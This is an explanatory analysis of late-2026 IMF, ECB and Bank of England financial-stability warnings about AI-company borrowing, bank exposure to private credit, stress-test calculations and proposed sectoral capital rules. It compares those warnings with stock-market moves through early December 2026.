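American banks' loans to nonbanks have risen by 18 percent this year, and their exposure to private equity and private credit by 30 percent, according to the October report as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site. *Large US banks' lending to private equity funds reaches $239bn* (Buttle, 2026) reports that JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America accounted for 80 percent of the latest quarterly increase at large American banks.

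A year earlier, the IMF had found a larger total of $497 billion, but that figure covered more banks, included private credit, and counted money that banks had promised but not yet lent. Banks in the United States and Europe had a combined exposure of about $4.5 trillion to nonbanks of all kinds, of which $2.6 trillion was loans and the rest was commitments to lend.

These promises can pass one borrower's need for cash on to a bank. Suppose a neocloud can't sell bonds and draws $1 billion from a credit line at a private credit fund. If the fund doesn't have that much cash, it draws on its own credit line at a bank. The bank must then lend more to a riskier borrower when it would prefer to cut back.

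In 2025, staff estimated what would happen if nonbanks drew all their credit lines and their loans became riskier. They used this formula for American banks:

ΔRWA = (1 − c) × w × D + s × L

ΔRWA is the increase in risk-weighted assets, D is the amount nonbanks newly draw, and L is what they already owe. The bank already counts a share c of its undrawn lines, and staff set c at 50 percent. The new loans have a risk weight w of 50 percent. The weight on existing loans rises from 20 to 50 percent, so s is 30 percentage points.

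If the invented bank has lent $60 billion to nonbanks and promised them another $40 billion, the newly drawn money adds 0.5 × 0.5 × $40 billion, or $10 billion, to its risk-weighted assets. The higher weight on existing loans adds 0.3 × $60 billion, or $18 billion. At the end of the slump, its risk-weighted assets are therefore $548 billion instead of $520 billion, and its capital ratio is 6.4 percent instead of 6.7 percent.

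When staff added this shock to the 2025 scenario, the share of weak banks in advanced economies rose from about 20 to 24 percent. All the additional weak banks were European, because the American banks most exposed to it were already weak without it. The headline figure of 18 percent did not include this shock, and Vamvakidis and Wu don't say whether the 22 percent figure does.

The calculation is still incomplete because it includes no defaults by nonbanks. Staff lacked the data to estimate credit losses, so they assumed only that the loans became riskier. They also left out derivatives and banks' ownership stakes in nonbanks. Staff separately compared nonbanks' credit lines with each bank's cash and easily sold securities. Assuming that depositors withdrew nothing, they found that 14 of 362 American banks, mostly small ones, would run short if nonbanks drew their credit lines in full.

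There is a good argument that actual losses would be small. A private credit fund might buy $150 million of loans with $100 million from investors and $50 million from a bank. The loans would have to lose two-thirds of their value before the bank lost anything. This helps explain why the October report, as the World Socialist Web Site quotes it, finds that these exposures "do not appear to pose systemic risks on their own", though they could cause meaningful losses under severe stress.

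The argument depends on the accuracy of the $150 million valuation. Loans held by private credit funds rarely trade, so there is often no market price to check it against. Volkova (2026), in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*, reports that a Boston Federal Reserve study found bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade, but that insight into the market is limited. Adrian (2025), in *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks*, called for better data on nonbanks' assets, debts and cash, and for closer attention to private credit funds especially.

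The danger is also unevenly spread. Large banks made 90 percent of American banks' loans to nonbanks in 2025, but regional and smaller banks had more of these loans relative to their capital. Five fund managers accounted for about a third of banks' loan commitments to private equity and private credit, so trouble at one of them could affect many banks at once.

### Pension funds, insurers and simultaneous sales

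Pension funds and insurers have bought more hard-to-sell assets, including private credit, and increased their use of derivatives, which can require cash at short notice. Vamvakidis and Wu add that these investors increasingly rely on the same asset managers, which makes them more likely to sell at the same time.

Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion, with $20 billion in assets it can't sell quickly and the rest in shares and bonds. If it needs $15 billion to cover losses on its derivatives, it has to sell about 19 percent of its shares and bonds. If it had put $40 billion into hard-to-sell assets, it would have to sell 25 percent. It would probably start with whatever had the most buyers, such as government bonds and the shares of large technology companies, because a hurried sale lowers those prices least.

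If many funds sold bonds at the same time, the fall in prices would also hurt banks that own the same bonds or have accepted them as collateral. A test that calculates each bank's losses from a fixed set of prices can miss these further losses.

Pension funds have an advantage over most other investors because their members can't all withdraw their savings at once. A fund without large derivative positions can wait for prices to recover, or even buy while others sell. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a November report from the euro area's central bank, finds that insurers and pension funds there have coped with rising yields and volatile markets. It also attributes banks' resilience to high capital, but describes nonbanks as a whole as vulnerable to losses on many assets at once. The IMF's view is similar, although the ECB is more reassuring about pension funds.

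### Higher capital requirements and what they would cost

Vamvakidis and Wu propose capital requirements and lending caps for whole sectors, namely AI, private credit and other nonbanks. The existing international limit on large exposures generally stops a bank from lending more than a quarter of its main capital to any one borrower. Under that rule, the invented bank, with $60 billion of main capital, could lend $15 billion to each of ten AI companies, even though all ten might fail in the same slump. A cap on lending to the whole sector would prevent the bank from doing this.

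Including nonbanks in the proposal is important because present rules give banks a reason to lend to funds rather than directly to companies. Suppose a bank aims for a capital ratio of 12 percent. It must hold $12 of capital against a $100 loan to a company with a risk weight of 100 percent, but only $2.40 against a $100 loan to a fund with a weight of 20 percent. If the bank makes $1.50 a year on the company loan and 50 cents on the fund loan, its return on capital is 12.5 percent for the company loan and 21 percent for the fund loan. Stricter rules for direct AI loans alone would widen that difference, and the funds could pass the money on to the same AI companies.

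If regulators raised the weight on the fund loan to 50 percent, the bank would need $6 of capital and its return would drop to about 8 percent. To earn 12.5 percent, it would have to charge the fund another quarter of a percentage point. The fund would pass some of this on to its borrowers, many of which are medium-sized companies with no connection to AI, even though the rule is meant partly for data centres.

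Regulators would also have to decide which loans count as AI loans. A loan to a neocloud clearly does, but a loan to a power station that sells half its electricity to data centres is harder to classify. So is a loan to Amazon, which could borrow for its warehouses and use its own cash for chips. Banks and borrowers could easily avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would make credit more expensive for much of the economy.

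The benefit for the weakest banks might be modest. If the invented bank had held extra capital equal to 5 percent of its $20 billion of AI loans, it would have entered the slump with another $1 billion. Its capital ratio would have ended at 6.9 percent instead of 6.7, still slightly below the limit, because most of its losses came from ordinary loans and bonds. Holding more capital against all loans would protect it better in a combined slump like the IMF's, but every borrower would pay for it. Rules for AI and nonbank loans are better suited to stopping those exposures from growing much larger.

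## How earlier warnings compare with what markets did

Between the IMF's warnings of October 2025 and October 2026, the S&P 500 rose by about 17 percent. By 4 December 2026 it had lost more than two-fifths of that gain. The rise and the fall are both weak evidence about whether the IMF was right, because its staff gave no date or probability for a correction. The danger they described also changed from one report to the next.

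### From high prices to debt and linked deals

In October 2025, IMF staff worried mainly about prices. In their chapter's summary, they described markets as complacent about trade tensions, geopolitics and government debt, and argued that prices well above fundamentals made a disorderly correction more likely if a shock came. AI came up only later in the chapter, as the reason investors were so hopeful about a few very large companies. Staff estimated that shares worldwide were about 10 percent overvalued, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025).

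The war in the Middle East dominated the April 2026 report. This time IMF staff mentioned AI on the summary page, but only as something a long war might harm, and they called the effect on financial stability "modest currently". The report also had new charts on AI companies' debts and circular deals, and boxes on how companies pay for data centres. Staff were therefore studying AI debt six months before they named an AI correction as one of the three main risks.

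By October 2026, the IMF's warning centred on borrowing and linked deals, and staff thought strong profits had eased the pressure on valuations. Hyperscalers had become far bigger borrowers in the bond market, so the change of focus had a basis in fact, even if a sceptic might say the IMF found a new reason to worry when the old one didn't produce a crash.

The Bank of England changed its emphasis in a similar way. In December, its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described American share valuations as close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. In July 2026 the Bank stressed that leverage in share markets had increased significantly (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026), and by November it was emphasising how AI companies raise money. This gives some support to the IMF's change of focus, but it is not independent confirmation, because the two institutions use much of the same data and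 read each other's work.

### What share prices did

The table shows the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, an index of Nasdaq-listed shares that is weighted heavily towards technology companies.

| Close on | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | 6,644 | 22,522 | The IMF warned about high prices |
| 13 October 2026 | 7,805 | 27,204 | First American trading day after the AI warning |
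| 25 November 2026 | about 7,183 | about 23,585 | Sell-off in AI shares |
| 1 December 2026 | 7,404 | 24,800 | Partial recovery |
| 4 December 2026 | 7,297 | 24,187 | Reports of weak revenue at OpenAI |

When the IMF published its warning on 14 April, share prices around the world had been falling since late February (A.Moneim, 2026, *Global financial stability risks rise as Middle East war fuels market volatility*). Bonds had also lost value because energy prices had jumped and investors expected more inflation. Share prices later recovered, and the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both closed at record highs on 6 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings*), so anyone who sold in April got less than the October price.

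Investors hardly reacted to the October 2026 warning. On 13 October the S&P 500 slipped by 0.02 percent and the Nasdaq by 0.15 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end lower amid chip selloff* (2026). Chip shares had begun to fall several days earlier. Hock Tan, the head of Broadcom, then warned that a shortage of capital could hold back AI construction more than shortages of chips, memory or electricity, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026). Tan, whose company profits from the boom as a supplier, was making a point close to the IMF's.

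The decline then became much larger. Both indexes had their worst week in months in mid-October, and technology shares fell again after the midterm elections in early November. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reports that the two indexes were on track for their worst November since 2008, amid worries about AI costs, borrowing and returns. On 25 November the S&P 500 was 8 percent below its 13 October level, and the Nasdaq was 13 percent below. Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, reported that the week was nevertheless the market's best in more than a year.

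On 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.4 percent. OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave fell sharply. Nvidia lost 7.8 percent, but senators had also questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips, and a news report had suggested that it would miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

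Journalists can rarely test the causes they give for a day's trading, but higher bond yields can't explain the fall in share prices between 13 October and 4 December. The yield on ten-year American government bonds fell from about 5.2 percent to 5.0 percent over that period, and lower yields raise share prices, other things being equal. Investors must have expected less profit or wanted a larger reward for risk.

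### How to judge a warning without a date or a probability

One year without a crash is very weak evidence against a warning that shares could crash, but a long run of such years should count against it. Suppose a critic thinks that shares have a 10 percent chance of crashing in any given year, while the IMF's warning implies a 20 percent chance. A reader who at first finds both views equally likely should give the IMF's view a 47 percent chance of being right after one year without a crash, and 24 percent after ten. A crash in the first year would instead raise that chance from 50 to 67 percent.

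The rise after October 2025 doesn't show that shares were fairly priced then. If the S&P 500 was 10 percent too expensive at 6,644, its fair value was about 6,040. For the index to be fairly priced at 7,805 a year later, its fair value would have had to grow by 29 percent. Strong profits may explain part of such an increase, but they would have to explain nearly all of it to eliminate the overvaluation.

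The S&P 500 has dropped by at least 10 percent from a high at some point in about half of all years since 1980, so an institution that warns twice a year will often seem to have predicted a fall. A fall alone would therefore not prove the IMF right. The IMF makes the more specific claim that disappointment about AI profits could start a fall and that debt and linked deals would deepen it, and people can check each step.

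| Step in the argument | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointing profits lower AI share prices | Prices drop after weak results at several AI companies | Profits disappoint but prices hold up for months |
| Investors' borrowing deepens the fall | Margin loans shrink fast, and unrelated shares held by the same funds fall too | AI shares fall by 30 percent and other shares hardly move |
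| Linked deals spread the losses | Suppliers that funded a failing customer lose more than similar suppliers that didn't | Rivals take over the customer's orders |
| The damage reaches the wider economy | Credit spreads widen generally and banks lend less | Companies outside AI borrow as easily as before |

By early December there was fairly good evidence for the first step. OpenAI's flat revenue is the kind of disappointment at a model developer that Georgieva had warned about, and it weakens the argument that demand for AI keeps beating forecasts. But if OpenAI's customers went to its rivals, the industry may still need just as many chips.

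There was much less evidence of forced selling. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell by about 3.8 percent on 4 December. If they still made up about 35 percent of the index, as in October 2025, they accounted for around nine-tenths of its loss that day, and the other shares fell by only about 0.2 percent on average. Investors also bought government bonds. Funds that urgently need cash usually sell whatever they can, so this pattern looks like investors changing their minds about AI.

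It is too early to judge the third step. AMD, which has promised some of its shares to OpenAI, fell 8.0 percent that day, while the memory maker Micron fell 4.5 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). AMD's ties to OpenAI might explain its larger fall, but so might the different chips the two companies make, and one day of prices is too little evidence to tell.

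Two of the IMF's earlier warnings look weaker now that events have tested them. In October 2025 staff warned that a shock could cause a disorderly correction. The start of the war was a severe shock, but in April staff found that markets were still working in an orderly way. They also warned that month that a long war could slow AI investment. That hasn't happened so far, although the conflict was still disrupting energy supplies in November. The system has held up better than staff feared, but they weren't wrong, because they said only that these things could happen.

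### The Bank of England in November 2026

The Bank of England published its assessment on 26 November, in the middle of the sell-off. It found that share valuations still looked stretched on some measures despite the recent falls, and that they depended heavily on technology companies delivering the profits investors expected from AI, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

The Bank of England was more worried about financing, which its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thought this made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another, and that several weaknesses could now cause harm at once. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice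 as much as the year before. That is about 8 percent of all investment-grade company bonds issued in the year, compared with the IMF's figure of 10 percent. The two institutions may define hyperscalers or AI-related bonds differently.

The Bank also reported how the system had coped so far, which the IMF couldn't do in October. Existing weaknesses had amplified some market moves. Hedge funds cutting their leveraged positions, for instance, seem to have helped push up French government bond yields. But the trouble had spread little between markets, and the British financial system had held up well. This is evidence that such weaknesses can amplify a fall without always turning it into a crisis.

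Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has also warned that AI profits could be as large as investors hope but arrive late. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) lists this risk alongside overvalued returns and a loss of public trust. If investors require 8 percent a year, a profit that arrives three years late is worth about a fifth less today. Companies that have borrowed would also pay interest during those three years.

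### Are the warnings too frequent or too mild?

People complained about too many correction warnings long before the AI boom. Peter Lynch, an American fund manager, argued in the 1990s that investors had lost far more money preparing for corrections than in the corrections themselves. The past year fits that view. An investor who sold an S&P 500 fund on 14 October 2025 missed a gain of about 10 percent by 4 December 2026, even after the sell-off, though interest on the cash would have offset some of this.

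The IMF is mainly advising governments and regulators, who need time to act. Regulators commonly give banks about a year to meet a higher capital requirement, so a warning that came only once prices were falling would be too late. A false alarm also does less harm when a regulator acts on it than when an investor does. Banks that hold a little more capital than they need charge slightly more for loans, whereas an investor who sells all their shares misses any further rise in prices.

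A better version of the complaint is that the IMF repeats its wording. IMF staff described risks to global financial stability as "elevated" in both October 2025 and April 2026. Regulators can't use a word that appears in every report to judge whether this year is more dangerous than last year. The details are more useful because they do change. The move from "modest" in April to one of three main risks in October gave regulators new information.

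Some investors think the selling will soon be over. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that on 1 December Luke Lango, a technology analyst, argued that selling pressure was running out because bad headlines had stopped pushing prices to new lows. Prices fell again three days later but stayed above their 25 November level, so Lango could still be right. But his argument covers only a few weeks of trading, and the debts that worry the IMF will take years to repay.

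Others are far more pessimistic than the IMF. Paul Tudor Jones, a hedge fund manager, said on 13 October that he would bet against American shares for the whole of 2027, because conditions resembled those just before the dot-com bubble burst. His forecast is easier to check than the IMF's, because it will be wrong if shares end 2027 higher than they began it. The strongest argument against his comparison is that the leading AI companies earn large profits, which many internet companies never did.

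In the World Socialist Web Site article, Nick Beams reads the IMF's report as taking another financial crisis for granted. Events in the autumn don't support such certainty, since the Nasdaq lost 13 percent in six weeks without any sign of a banking crisis. But a fall of that size is only a mild test for banks, and one two or three times as large could still leave major lenders short of capital.

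The IMF could answer both kinds of critic by including a probability in its warning, such as a 15 percent chance that American shares will be at least a fifth lower in a year. Readers could then compare its forecasts with what happened. Staff might reasonably hesitate, because investors could treat the figure as advice to sell. It would also take decades of such forecasts to show whether 15 percent was about right.
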